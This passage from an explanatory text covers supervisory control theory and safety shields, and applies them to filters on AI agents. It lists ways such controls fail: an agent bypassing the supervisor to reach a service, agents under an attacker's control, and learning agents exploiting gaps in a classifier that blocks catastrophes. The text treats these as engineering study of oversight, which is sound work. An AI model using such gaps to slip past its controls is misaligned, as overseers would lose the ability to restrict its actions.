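Without this second requirement, a supervisor that disables every controllable event could count as good. The nonblocking condition rules out such a supervisor if the work starts in an unmarked state and cannot finish without a controllable event. It does not rule one out for Cai's printer, because a printer that stays idle is always in a completed state.

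Wonham and colleagues explain that the theory therefore also requires the supervisor to be maximally permissive, which means that it allows everything the other requirements permit. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) lists four objectives: the supervisor keeps the system safe, never disables an uncontrollable event, leaves the system nonblocking and restricts it no more than these three aims require.

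### What disabling can achieve

As in the subset proof, a supervisor assigns each history a set of allowed events, which always includes the uncontrollable ones. If the plant can produce several of the allowed events, it determines which one happens.

*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a coffee machine that can grind beans, brew and pour. One recipe uses one grind and two brews, and a stronger one uses two grinds and three brews. After the first grind, the supervisor allows either grinding or brewing, so the machine's next step determines the recipe. After a second grind, the supervisor blocks a third, because no recipe uses three grinds and the machine could never pour that cup. The paper compares the plant, here the coffee machine, to a semi-autonomous system, which is also a fair description of an AI agent behind a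 filter.

Some requirements are beyond any supervisor because they depend on uncontrollable events. Let L be the set of histories that the plant can produce without a supervisor, and let Σu be the set of uncontrollable events. Suppose the designer wants the completed histories to be exactly those in a set K. Then K is controllable if

pre(K)Σu ∩ L ⊆ pre(K).

Here pre(K)Σu contains every history formed by adding one uncontrollable event to an opening stretch of a history in K. The condition means that if the plant can still complete a history in K, it can still do so after any uncontrollable event that occurs.

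For Cai's printer, the requirement that nobody stops a job by hand passes this test, because a supervisor can disable stopping. The requirement that the printer works but never breaks down fails it, because a working printer can always break down.

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a survey from 1989, state exactly when a suitable supervisor exists. Assume that the plant is nonblocking to begin with. Let C be the set of all its completed histories, and let K be a non-empty subset of C. There is a nonblocking supervisor under which the completed histories are exactly those in K if and only if

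1. K is controllable, and
2. pre(K) ∩ C = K.

The second condition is needed because a supervisor cannot change which states are marked. If a history in K passes through a marked state, the shorter history that ends there is also complete, so K must contain it. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the theorem that needs only the first condition, because that version also lets the supervisor determine which completed histories count.

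The proof shows how to build the supervisor. After each history in pre(K), the supervisor allows all uncontrollable events and only those controllable events that keep the history in pre(K). Because K is controllable, the uncontrollable events also keep the history in pre(K). The system can therefore produce exactly the histories in pre(K), and each can continue to a completed history in K. The second condition ensures that the system produces no other completed histories.

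Conversely, suppose that K is not controllable. Then some history h in pre(K) can be followed by an uncontrollable event that leads out of pre(K). Any supervisor that makes all of K possible must let the plant reach h, and it cannot prevent the event. The supervisor therefore fails, because after the event the plant either can never complete its work or completes it with a history outside K.

### The algorithm

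A designer's first choice of K is often not controllable. The task is then to find the largest part of it that a nonblocking supervisor can enforce. The algorithm starts from an automaton that combines the plant with the requirements, so that each state records everything the requirements depend on. If a rule limits the number of breakdowns, for instance, "broken for the first time" and "broken for the second time" are separate states. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

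1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
3. Remove every state from which no route through the remaining states leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

The supervisor disables every controllable event that would take the plant from a remaining state to a removed one.

The repetition is needed because each removal can create new problems, as one of Cai's examples shows. A warehouse robot has to deliver an item without entering the area where people work. Engineers can stop it only where there is a traffic light. On the upper route, the robot passes through three areas, and from the third it can drive into the workers' area. There are lights before the first and third areas, but none before the second or the workers' area.

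Step 1 removes the workers' area. Step 2 removes the third area, because no light can stop the robot from driving on from there into the workers' area. With the third area removed, the robot cannot complete its delivery from the second, so step 3 removes the second too. On the next pass, step 2 removes the first area, because no light can stop the robot from driving on into the second. The supervisor therefore keeps the first light red, which blocks the first of the four moves that would take the robot to the workers, and the robot takes the lower route.

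Ramadge and Wonham's survey has another example, in which a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. Each animal has its own doors, and the supervisor can close any of them except one that lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to their starting positions, the cat in room 2 and the mouse in room 4.

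When the mouse enters room 3, the supervisor shuts the cat in room 2, even though the cat's only exit leads to room 0, which is empty. If the cat went to room 0, the mouse's only exit would lead to the cat. From there, the cat would have two exits, one to the mouse and one to room 1, where it could reach the mouse through the door that never closes. The supervisor could keep them apart only by leaving all three exits shut for good, and then neither could return home.

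### Why the result is the most permissive

Every supervisor that meets the requirements must avoid every state the algorithm removes. To see why, suppose that one such supervisor lets the plant reach at least one removed state. Of the removed states the plant can reach under this supervisor, take one that the algorithm removed earliest.

- Step 1 cannot have removed it, because an acceptable supervisor never lets the plant reach a forbidden state.
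- If step 2 removed it, an uncontrollable event leads from it to a state that the algorithm had already removed. The supervisor cannot prevent that event.
- If step 3 removed it, every route from it to completion passes through a state that the algorithm had already removed. The supervisor is nonblocking, so it must leave one of those routes open.

In the last two cases, the plant can reach a state that the algorithm removed even earlier, which contradicts the choice of state. The computed supervisor disables only events that lead to removed states, so no acceptable supervisor can allow those events.

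Ramadge and Wonham give a more general reason. If two sets of histories are controllable, their union is too, so merging all the controllable subsets of K produces a single largest one. They point out that some extensions of the theory have no such best solution, for example when messages between the plant and the supervisor arrive late. Wonham and colleagues add that a best solution may not exist when the supervisor cannot observe every event, because different supervisors may each allow something that the others must refuse. Filters on AI agents are often in this position, since they observe the agent's proposed actions but not everything else that happens on the computer.

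Even the most permissive supervisor may allow very little. Cai considers a rule that the printer may break down only once. Under this rule, the most permissive supervisor allows one breakdown and one repair, then blocks the printer from ever starting again. The printer stays idle forever, but the system counts as nonblocking because idle is a marked state. If the rule is that the printer must never break down, the algorithm removes the working state, and the supervisor blocks the printer from starting at all. To rule this out, a designer has to mark only states in which the printer has done some work.

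If the algorithm removes the initial state, the result is empty, and no supervisor can meet the requirements just by disabling events. The designer then has to relax a requirement, make more events controllable, change the plant, or let the supervisor do more than disable events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) describes supervisors that can force some events to happen before an uncontrollable event does. Such a supervisor can enforce requirements that disabling alone cannot, but it is no longer block-only.

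### Two processes and two resources

Suppose two processes share resources A and B, such as two database records. Process 1 takes A, then takes B, does its work and releases both. Process 2 does the same but takes B before A. Each process either holds nothing, holds one resource, holds both, or has finished, so together they have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states. The supervisor can refuse any request for a resource, but it cannot prevent a process that holds both from finishing. The only marked state is the one in which both processes have finished.

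The safety requirement is that the two processes never hold the same resource at once. A filter that enforces only this rule refuses a request exactly when the other process already holds the resource. Suppose process 1 takes A, and process 2 then requests B. B is free, so the filter allows the request. Process 1 now needs B and process 2 needs A, and the filter has to refuse both requests forever. Neither process breaks the rule, but neither can finish. If each request that the filter would allow is equally likely to come next, half of all runs end this way.

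The algorithm finds the problem in advance:

1. Step 1 removes the three states in which both processes hold the same resource, leaving 13.
2. Step 2 removes nothing. The only uncontrollable event is a process finishing, which releases resources and so cannot lead to a forbidden state.
3. Step 3 removes the state in which each process holds one resource, because both ways out of it lead to forbidden states. That leaves 12.
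4. On the second pass, neither step removes anything. Only requests, which are controllable, lead to the state that step 3 removed, and every remaining state still has a route to completion.

The resulting supervisor differs from the simple filter in two situations:

| Situation | The exclusive-use filter refuses | The nonblocking supervisor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 holds A, and process 2 has not started | Nothing | Process 2's request for B |
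| Process 2 holds B, and process 1 has not started | Nothing | Process 1's request for A |
| Process 1 holds both, and process 2 has not started | Process 2's request for B | Process 2's request for B |
| Process 2 holds both, and process 1 has not started | Process 1's request for A | Process 1's request for A |
| Each process holds one resource | Both remaining requests | This state cannot arise |

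In the first two rows, the supervisor refuses a request for a resource that is free, because granting it would leave no way for either process to finish. The refusal would look like a mistake to someone reading a log of the supervisor's decisions, since granting the request would break no rule.

The example also shows what "most permissive" means for a supervisor. Each process has three events in a fixed order, so the six events can occur in 20 orders. Only two of these maintain exclusive use throughout and let both processes finish. In one, process 1 finishes before process 2 starts, and in the other, the reverse happens. The computed supervisor allows both. A supervisor that always made process 2 wait would also be safe and nonblocking, but it would allow only the first order.

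The answer changes if a process can take a resource without the supervisor's permission. Suppose the supervisor cannot refuse process 2's request for B. It must refuse process 1's request for A until process 2 has finished, even if both resources are free, because process 2 could take B at any moment. If the supervisor cannot refuse process 1's request for A either, the algorithm removes the initial state, which means no pattern of refusals can guarantee both exclusive use and a way to finish.

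Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the processes. *Synthesis and Implementation of Distributed Supervisory Controllers with Communication Delays* (2021) describes the same circular wait between locks that distributed supervisors use to coordinate their actions. Its solution is to make every process acquire the locks in the same order. If process 2 also had to take A first, it would hold nothing while it waited for process 1, and the exclusive-use filter would be enough.

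In other cases, the supervisor has to delay new work. *A Process Algebra for Supervisory Coordination* (2011) models a production line whose first supervisor satisfies every control rule but can still deadlock. The improved supervisor accepts a request for a new part only after the previous product is on the vehicle that takes it away.

Circular dependencies also show where an engineer needs the algorithm. Goorden and colleagues studied models of large installations such as road tunnels, in which each rule makes an action depend on the state of other components. They proved that the original rules already give a nonblocking and maximally permissive supervisor if the models meet certain modelling conditions and the dependencies form no loop. If there are loops, an engineer needs to run the algorithm only on the components in those loops. The two processes form such a loop, since process 1's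 request for B depends on what process 2 holds, and process 2's request for A depends on what process 1 holds.

### Deadlocks in real programs

The algorithm needs a model of the whole system, and these models grow quickly. Ramadge and Wonham showed that their method finds the largest controllable set in at most mn passes, where m is the number of states in the plant and n is the number in the automaton for the requirement. But each component added to the plant multiplies m by that component's own number of states, so ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, joint states. A computer on which an AI agent can run any command has far more. Engineers can therefore apply the method only to a simplified model of one part of such a computer, for example the locks that programs hold.

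*Gadara* (Wang, Kelly and colleagues) does this for ordinary C programs. Such programs often run several threads, or streams of instructions, at once. A thread acquires a lock before it uses shared data, and two threads that acquire the same locks in opposite orders can deadlock like the two processes. Gadara analyses the source code before the program runs, computes which lock requests could lead to a deadlock, and inserts instructions that postpone those requests. A thread may therefore have to wait for a lock that no thread holds.

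Gadara avoids listing every joint state by using a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places as events happen. A token in one place might mean that a lock is free. A deadlock corresponds to a group of places that has lost all its tokens and can never regain any. Gadara adds places whose tokens control when a thread may take a lock. The new places can create new deadlocks, so Gadara repeats the analysis until the model contains none, much as the basic algorithm repeats its steps.

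In benchmark tests, Gadara prevented all the deadlocks that the researchers had planted and slowed programs by at most 18%. On OpenLDAP, a widely used directory server, it found and prevented known and previously unknown deadlocks and slowed the server by at most 10%. Wang and colleagues note that running one thread at a time would also prevent many deadlocks, but would defeat the purpose of having several threads. Gadara postpones a request only if, according to its model, granting it could lead to a deadlock.

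The model can be wrong, however. Suppose a program acquires a lock if a condition is true and later releases it if the same condition is true. Gadara's model does not capture the fact that the two tests always agree, so it treats the program as if it might never release the lock. Gadara may then postpone harmless lock requests. Programmers can correct such errors by annotating the code. Gadara also cannot help a program that is certain to deadlock, such as one in which a thread waits for a lock it already holds. It issues a warning instead, which is the practical equivalent of an empty result.

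An unnecessary refusal does little harm here because it only postpones the thread's request. The thread waits, as it would for a busy lock, and then continues as before. Wang and colleagues can therefore say that Gadara never makes a correct program behave incorrectly. An AI agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else, so a supervisor for an agent would need a model that also includes everything the agent might do in response.

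## What can a nonblocking supervisor still fail to deliver?

A nonblocking supervisor always leaves a system some way to finish its work, but it cannot make the system take it, let alone in time. A second supervisor can also block the way the first left open. Control theorists have remedies for these problems, but meeting a real-time deadline requires a supervisor that can do more than block actions.

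### Filters that block each other

Suppose an agent has to test a new version of a program and deploy it. One filter allows deployment only after the test. Another allows the test only after deployment, because its author wants to test the program under real conditions. Each filter is nonblocking by itself, because the agent can still finish both tasks in the order that filter requires. With both filters in force, the agent can do neither task. An auditor who checks the filters one at a time will miss this conflict.

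Safety rules, such as those enforced by Schneider's halting monitors, combine more easily than nonblocking guarantees. Two supervisors may each leave the agent a way to finish, but if those ways differ, the agent may have none when both supervisors run together.

To state the condition exactly, take two nonblocking supervisors that watch the same events, and let A and B be the sets of completed histories that are possible under each. The supervisors are nonconflicting if

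pre(A) ∩ pre(B) = pre(A ∩ B).

The left side contains every history that both supervisors allow. The right side contains only those that can still lead to a completed history that both allow. In the example, A contains only "test, deploy" and B contains only "deploy, test". The left side includes the empty history, because it is an opening stretch of both sequences. The right side contains no histories at all, because A and B share none, so the filters conflict before the agent has done anything.

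If A and B do have completed histories in common, engineers can resolve a conflict by adding a coordinator, an extra supervisor that blocks whatever leads to a dead end. *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen, 2013) gives an abstract example similar to this one. Two agents each prepare half of a software release for either Monday or Tuesday, and both halves must be ready for the same day. Each agent's supervisor allows either day, since either could lead to a release. But if one agent prepares for Monday and the other for Tuesday, neither release can happen. If both pick at random, half of all runs end without a release. A coordinator lets the first agent pick either day, then blocks the second agent from picking the other.

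No order of the test and the deployment satisfies both filters, and a coordinator cannot fix this because it can only refuse actions. Someone has to change a rule. For instance, the team could split deployment into a trial release, which needs no test, and a full release, which does.

Conflicts are a regular problem in large plants, where engineers often compute a separate supervisor for each requirement from only the components it concerns. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (2025) notes that such supervisors generally fail to be nonblocking together, even though each is nonblocking alone, and adds coordinators above them. A coordinator must also observe enough events. In the release example, the two agents share only the release events, and a coordinator that observed only those would detect the conflict too late, so it must also observe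 which day each agent picks. Komenda and colleagues' method extends the set of observed events until it is sufficient, but they prove that finding the smallest such extension is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Detecting a conflict can be hard too. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) shows how the difficulty depends on the events that the supervisors share. Checking that one ordinary automaton is nonblocking takes time proportional to its size. Nonblocking automata that share no events cannot conflict. If they share events and the number of automata has no limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Experts believe that no efficient general method exists. The problem is NP-complete even if the automata share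 only one event, such as the tick of a clock.

These results describe the worst case. Masopust also reports that a program by Malik could check several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers. That would be enough for many sets of simple filters, but twelve filters with five states each can have 244 million joint states.

### Completion that can always wait

A single nonblocking supervisor can also leave work undone. Zhang and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle that moves between six zones. Customers hand over and collect packages in zones 1 and 2, so these are the marked states, and the other four zones are for storage. Roadworks close the route from zone 0 through zone 5 to zone 4. The ordinary algorithm produces a supervisor that keeps the vehicle off this route and ensures that it can always reach a customer. But the vehicle can also drive back and forth between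 zones 3 and 4 indefinitely, leaving customers waiting. The supervisor still counts as nonblocking because zone 3 has roads to both zones 1 and 2, so the vehicle could leave the loop whenever it is there.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition with a limit of N steps. For each unmarked state x that the system can reach, let R(x) be the set of all routes from x to the first marked state on the way. Ordinary nonblocking requires only that R(x) is never empty. A system is quantitatively nonblocking if, in addition,

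|r| ≤ N for every route r in R(x),

where |r| is the number of steps in r. The limit applies to every route and not just the shortest, because the supervisor cannot choose which of the allowed events happens next. A loop through unmarked states breaks the condition for any N, since the vehicle could go round it any number of times before finishing.

An engineer can compute the most permissive supervisor of this kind in two stages:

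1. Count the steps that the system takes between marked states, and remove every continuation that would exceed the limit.
2. Run the ordinary algorithm on the result, so that the supervisor never has to disable an uncontrollable event.

If the vehicle must always reach a customer within three steps, the first stage removes the repeated trips between zones 3 and 4. It also removes another way out of zone 4, which would make the journey too long for a vehicle that had come from zone 3. But the supervisor cannot stop the vehicle from leaving zone 4 that way, so the second stage removes the move from zone 3 to zone 4. Zhang and colleagues point out that blocking this move is the only way to guarantee the service. As with the two processes and their shared resources, the supervisor must block a step that looks harmless.

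The new supervisor treats the two service areas as interchangeable, so the vehicle can still drive back and forth between zones 2 and 3 without ever visiting zone 1. To protect customers in zone 1, Zhang and colleagues define another version with a separate step limit for each marked state, such as three for zone 1 and four for zone 2.

As with Schneider's monitors, however, limiting the number of steps does not limit the time taken, because a vehicle that stands still takes no steps and so never exceeds the limit.

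### Work that never ends

Some systems have no final state. A security robot should keep patrolling, and an agent that watches a mail server should keep watching. Success for them means returning to a marked state again and again. In *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021) use the Greek letter ω (omega), the usual symbol for an endless sequence, to name a version of the nonblocking condition for endless runs.

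One example is a robot that moves between five zones. It can recharge in zones 0 and 3, which are marked. It must stay out of zone 4, which is dangerous, and keep inspecting zone 1. The robot can drive from zone 1 to zone 2, and from there to either charger or back to zone 1.

Suppose a supervisor only keeps the robot out of zone 4. The robot always has a next move, so the system is free of deadlock. It can always reach a charger, so the system is nonblocking. Yet the robot may drive back and forth between zones 1 and 2 forever, inspecting zone 1 repeatedly as required but never recharging. The system is still deadlock-free and nonblocking because these conditions concern only what the robot could do after a finite history, and at every moment it could still go and recharge.

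Jiao and colleagues call a system ω-nonblocking if it meets three conditions:

- Every finite history can continue to a marked state.
- Every finite history can continue forever.
- Every endless run visits marked states infinitely often.

The last condition rules out the robot's loop. It is stricter than the usual ban on livelock, which applies only to loops with no way out.

The method has to treat recharging and inspection as separate requirements. The older method for endless runs uses a single list of places and accepts a run if it keeps returning to any of them. If the chargers were added to that list, the robot could satisfy the requirement by going back and forth between zone 2 and the charger in zone 3, without ever inspecting zone 1 again. Restricting the list to places that are both chargers and inspection points also fails, because there are none.

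Unlike the ordinary problem, this one may have no most permissive solution. A supervisor could let the robot make any fixed number of trips between zones 1 and 2 before it has to recharge. Each of these supervisors is acceptable, and those with higher limits are more permissive. But a supervisor that allowed everything they allow would have no limit, so it would also allow the endless loop. Jiao and colleagues' method therefore has to choose one acceptable supervisor. In the robot example, the chosen supervisor blocks certain moves from zone 2 to zones 1 and 3, which breaks both bad loops.

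A finite supervisor that meets the last condition also limits the number of steps between charges. In a long enough stretch without a charge, the system would repeat a state, and the robot could then follow that loop forever, which the condition rules out. But the designer does not choose this limit, and the battery may run out sooner. If the robot has to recharge within a certain number of moves, the designer has to state that number as a requirement.

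### Deadlines and forced events

All these supervisors control the system by disabling events, so none of them can make the vehicle set off or the robot go to its charger. In 1994, Brandin and Wonham published a version of the theory that includes time by representing each tick of a clock as an event. A supervisor cannot disable the tick, but it can force certain other events to happen before the next tick. The tick therefore counts as uncontrollable only when the supervisor has no such event to force.

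For example, suppose a server's security certificate expires at the second tick unless the agent renews it first. Renewal is controllable, the tick is not, and the only marked state is the one in which the agent has renewed the certificate. The designer forbids the state in which it has expired. With disabling alone, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It removes the expired state, because it is forbidden.
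2. It removes the state after one tick, because another tick leads to expiry.
3. It removes the initial state, because a tick leads to the state after one tick.

Nothing is left, so no pattern of refusals can guarantee renewal in time. The supervisor could only refuse the renewal, which would make matters worse. If the supervisor can force the renewal, the answer changes:

| Situation | With disabling alone | If renewal can be forced |
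|---|---|---|
| No ticks yet | No guarantee is possible | Allow the agent to renew or wait |
| One tick, not renewed | The next tick cannot be stopped | Force the renewal |
| Two ticks, not renewed | The certificate has expired | This state cannot arise |

The supervisor leaves the agent free until the last moment and intervenes only if the agent has not acted by then. A supervisor that could force the delivery in Basin and colleagues' example would likewise meet that deadline.

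*Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, by Reniers and Cai, gives a general theory of such supervisors, in which a forced event can come before any other event and not just before a tick. It calls a set K of completed histories forcibly controllable if at least one of the following holds after every history in pre(K):

- Every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce keeps the history in pre(K).
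- Some forcible event keeps the history in pre(K), and no event that the supervisor cannot force does so.

The first option is the ordinary condition for controllability. The second applies when an uncontrollable event would violate the plan and the supervisor prevents it by forcing another event. In the certificate example, the first option holds at the start and the second after one tick. Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor can produce exactly the completed histories in K if and only if K is forcibly controllable. They also show that a most permissive solution exists, and that the worst-case computing time grows at the same rate as the ordinary algorithm's.

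A supervisor that can force events may need to refuse fewer of them. In one case study, two machines work in sequence with room for one part between them. The ordinary supervisor sometimes refuses to start the first machine because it cannot guarantee room for the finished part. The forcing supervisor can allow the start in some of these situations because it can start or repair the second machine before the finished part needs the space.

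Forcing works only if the event is possible at that moment and takes effect quickly enough. If renewing a certificate takes longer than one tick, forcing the renewal after the first tick is too late. Another filter can also remove the option, for instance by refusing every renewal that a person has not approved. If the algorithm later has to disable every event it was relying on forcing in a state, it removes that state as well. Reniers and Cai assume that the supervisor sees every event. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

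In this theory, a supervisor can force an event only if the plant could have produced it at that point anyway. Forcing it just rules out the alternatives, so the possible histories are still a subset of the original ones, with no new bad ones. But a fallback action that an AI agent would never have proposed can introduce new bad histories.

### The missing model of the agent

All these methods require a model of the system before anyone adds a supervisor. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) describes the resulting supervisor as "correct-by-construction", but it is correct only for the models the engineer supplied. An engineer can list the states of a delivery vehicle, but nobody can write a comparable list for a language model, because its next proposal may depend on every word it has read.

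Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, avoid part of this problem by not modeling the language model. They use a Petri net, the kind of model behind Gadara, to track only approvals, budgets and past actions. An approval is a token that a deployment uses up, so the agent cannot use it twice. The supervisor checks each proposed tool call against the net and makes no assumption about what the agent will propose. Its safety guarantee therefore covers every sequence of proposals, including those from an agent under an attacker's control.

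The guarantee still depends on the net matching the real system. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions that ensure this and describe what can go wrong without them. The net might start with an approval that nobody gave. The software that translates tool calls might translate a command to delete the production database as one to delete a test copy. The list of forbidden states might leave out a leaked password. The agent might reach the deployment service without going through the supervisor, or an emergency freeze on releases might never reach the net. Gu and Zhu consider the translation step the most prone to error.

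A good model can also reveal a flaw in the system itself. One example is an agent that tests, scans and deploys software. If nobody can stop a rollout once it has begun, the release may go live after the company has frozen all releases because of an incident. No supervisor that allows such a rollout can guarantee that this never happens. The remedy is to split the rollout into two phases, so that the supervisor can still block the second.

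The guarantee of completion is much weaker than the guarantee of safety. In this model, a run counts as finished if the agent completes the task, gives up, or hands the task to a person. A nonblocking supervisor therefore ensures only that the run can end, possibly without a deployment. Even when the supervisor leaves a way to deploy, the agent may never propose the necessary steps.

Gu and Zhu also question whether the most permissive supervisor is the best one for an agent that tries again after each refusal. An allowed action may leave the agent repeatedly asking for something forbidden. They show that refusing the earlier action can prevent many later refusals, with no limit on how many. In one example, the agent may ask to deploy too early, but only after it has run the tests. If the probability of that request is above 43/60 (about 72%), the supervisor that hinders the agent least blocks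 the tests until the security scan is done.

To compute this supervisor, an engineer needs to know how likely the agent is to propose each action. A wrong estimate can make the agent waste more attempts, but it cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the supervisor only adds refusals to those of a safe one. The calculation also assumes that these probabilities depend only on the state of the net, but a real agent reads the refusal and may change its plan.

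## Do shields for learning agents preserve progress?

A shield is a filter that engineers compute from a formal model to keep a learning agent within a safety requirement. A standard shield always leaves the agent at least one safe action, but it does not ensure that the agent finishes its task. The model covers only the agent's surroundings, so the safety guarantee holds whatever the agent has learned. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent begins by trying actions almost at random. Some newer shields also protect progress, but those that push an agent towards its goal do more than block actions.

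### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game between the agent and its surroundings:

1. The engineer writes the safety requirement as an automaton in which some states are unsafe.
2. The engineer adds a simplified model of the surroundings. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen.
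3. The two together form the game. In each round the surroundings produce an observation, and then the agent picks an action.
4. A computer finds the winning states, from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the surroundings do. It starts with all the safe states and removes any in which some observation would leave the agent with no action that leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes.
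5. The shield disables every action that leads out of the winning states.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

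When the water is low, the shield disables "closed" and leaves only "open". The agent must choose a setting every second, so leaving it one option in effect makes the choice for it. Refusals could not guarantee that an agent renewed a security certificate in time, because the agent could always wait. In the tank model, waiting means choosing "closed", which the shield can disable.

Engineers can attach a shield in two ways. In the block-only version, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice. In the other, it checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield runs the first safe one. The shield chooses an action itself only if every ranked action is unsafe, so the ranking works like a rejection budget with a fallback action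 at the end.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise round a block. With a shield that took two seconds to compute, the car never crashed and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

How the shield responds to unsafe choices can affect progress even if the safety guarantee stays the same. In another experiment, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. It found the best route when it ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe ones, but settled on worse routes when it submitted a single action or received penalties.

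### Safe but unfinished

If the model is right, a shield always leaves the agent at least one allowed action, so there is never a deadlock. In a winning state, the agent has at least one action that leads to another winning state, whatever it observes. The shield allows that action, and the same is true in the next state.

This argument does not show that the car will make progress toward a goal. The simulated car can turn in a circle with a radius of about 23 pixels, so on a clear stretch it could circle forever without crashing, and the shield would allow every step. The car made progress in the experiment because it earned reward for driving clockwise.

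A shield may also let an agent make its goal unreachable. If a robot enters an empty room and the door locks behind it, the robot is safe, so the room counts as a winning state in the safety game. The algorithm for a nonblocking supervisor would remove the room because the robot can't complete its task from there, but the safety game has no such step.

Designers can turn some goals into safety requirements by adding deadlines. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) does this for a surveillance drone. If a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone should visit a suitable location within seven steps, and if its battery is low, it should reach its landing site within ten. It must also leave a restricted zone within two steps of entering. The shield can enforce such deadlines because it overwrites commands.

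But overwriting can put the drone out of step with the software that plans its route. In their example, the planner tells the drone to stay in the restricted zone, and the shield sends it to a neighbouring location instead. The planner then issues its next command as if the drone were still in the zone. The drone can't fly directly from its real position to the new destination, so the shield has to change that command too. If the operator keeps changing the destination, the drone may never catch up. An earlier type of shield is guaranteed to return control within a fixed number of steps, but no such shield exists for this drone. Humphrey and colleagues' version lets the drone catch up when the planner's commands allow it, such as a command to wait.

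A plain refusal would avoid the mismatch if it were reported to the planner, but the drone would then stay in the restricted zone past its deadline.

### Shields that allow some risk

In many situations no action is perfectly safe, and a shield that insists on certainty would have nothing to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let r(a) be the lowest probability of a safety violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action a, and let r* be the smallest of these values in the current state. With a strictness δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

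δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. It always allows the safest action, since δ · r* can't exceed r*, so it never causes a deadlock. A shield with an absolute threshold, which blocks every action above a fixed risk, may have to block them all. For example, take a robot with three possible actions in each of two places:

| Place | Risks of the three actions | Allowed at δ = 0.5 | Allowed with a 5% limit |
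|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor | 2%, 3%, 10% | 2% and 3% | 2% and 3% |
| Crowded corridor | 20%, 30%, 60% | 20% and 30% | None |

The relative shield always leaves the agent an action, but it sets no fixed limit on the total risk. Each r(a) is the risk if the agent makes the safest possible choices after a. At δ = 0.5, however, every choice can double the risk, so five poor choices could raise it from 1% to 32%. Jansen and colleagues note that a designer can get a firm guarantee by calculating risk as if the agent's later choices were the worst possible and applying an absolute limit, but this can bring back deadlock. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives a test for whether a shield keeps the risk of a whole run within a fixed limit, whatever policy the agent follows.

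The formula can also prevent progress. If some action has no risk, then r* is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk unless δ is exactly zero. A robot that is completely safe while parked could therefore stay parked forever. Jansen and colleagues propose lowering δ when progress stalls and restoring it once the agent gets moving, but this would free the parked robot only if δ fell to zero.

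One shield for the game Pac-Man looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. The shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40% with two ghosts, and from 1% to 7% with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games either way, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player, so the shield often only delayed the player's defeat.

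A stricter shield can also make an agent lose. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of Snake in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first. A very strict shield kept its snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

Shielding does not always involve such a trade-off. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal near lava on slippery ground. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few accidents, while an unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept having accidents. These shields had a model of the ground from the start. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the model from the agent's own experience,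 so the agent has to explore to improve the model, sometimes beyond what the current shield allows.

### What agents learn behind a shield

A person can do the blocking when nobody has a formal model. In *Trial without Error* (2018), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a classifier on the person's decisions to take over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more complex, they became rarer but still happened, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers also estimated that harder environments would need an impractical amount of human labour.

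An agent that trains behind a shield may not learn to be safe without it. Könighofer and colleagues trained Snake agents with and without shields, then had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Some of the training shields also penalized the agent for each action they blocked.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
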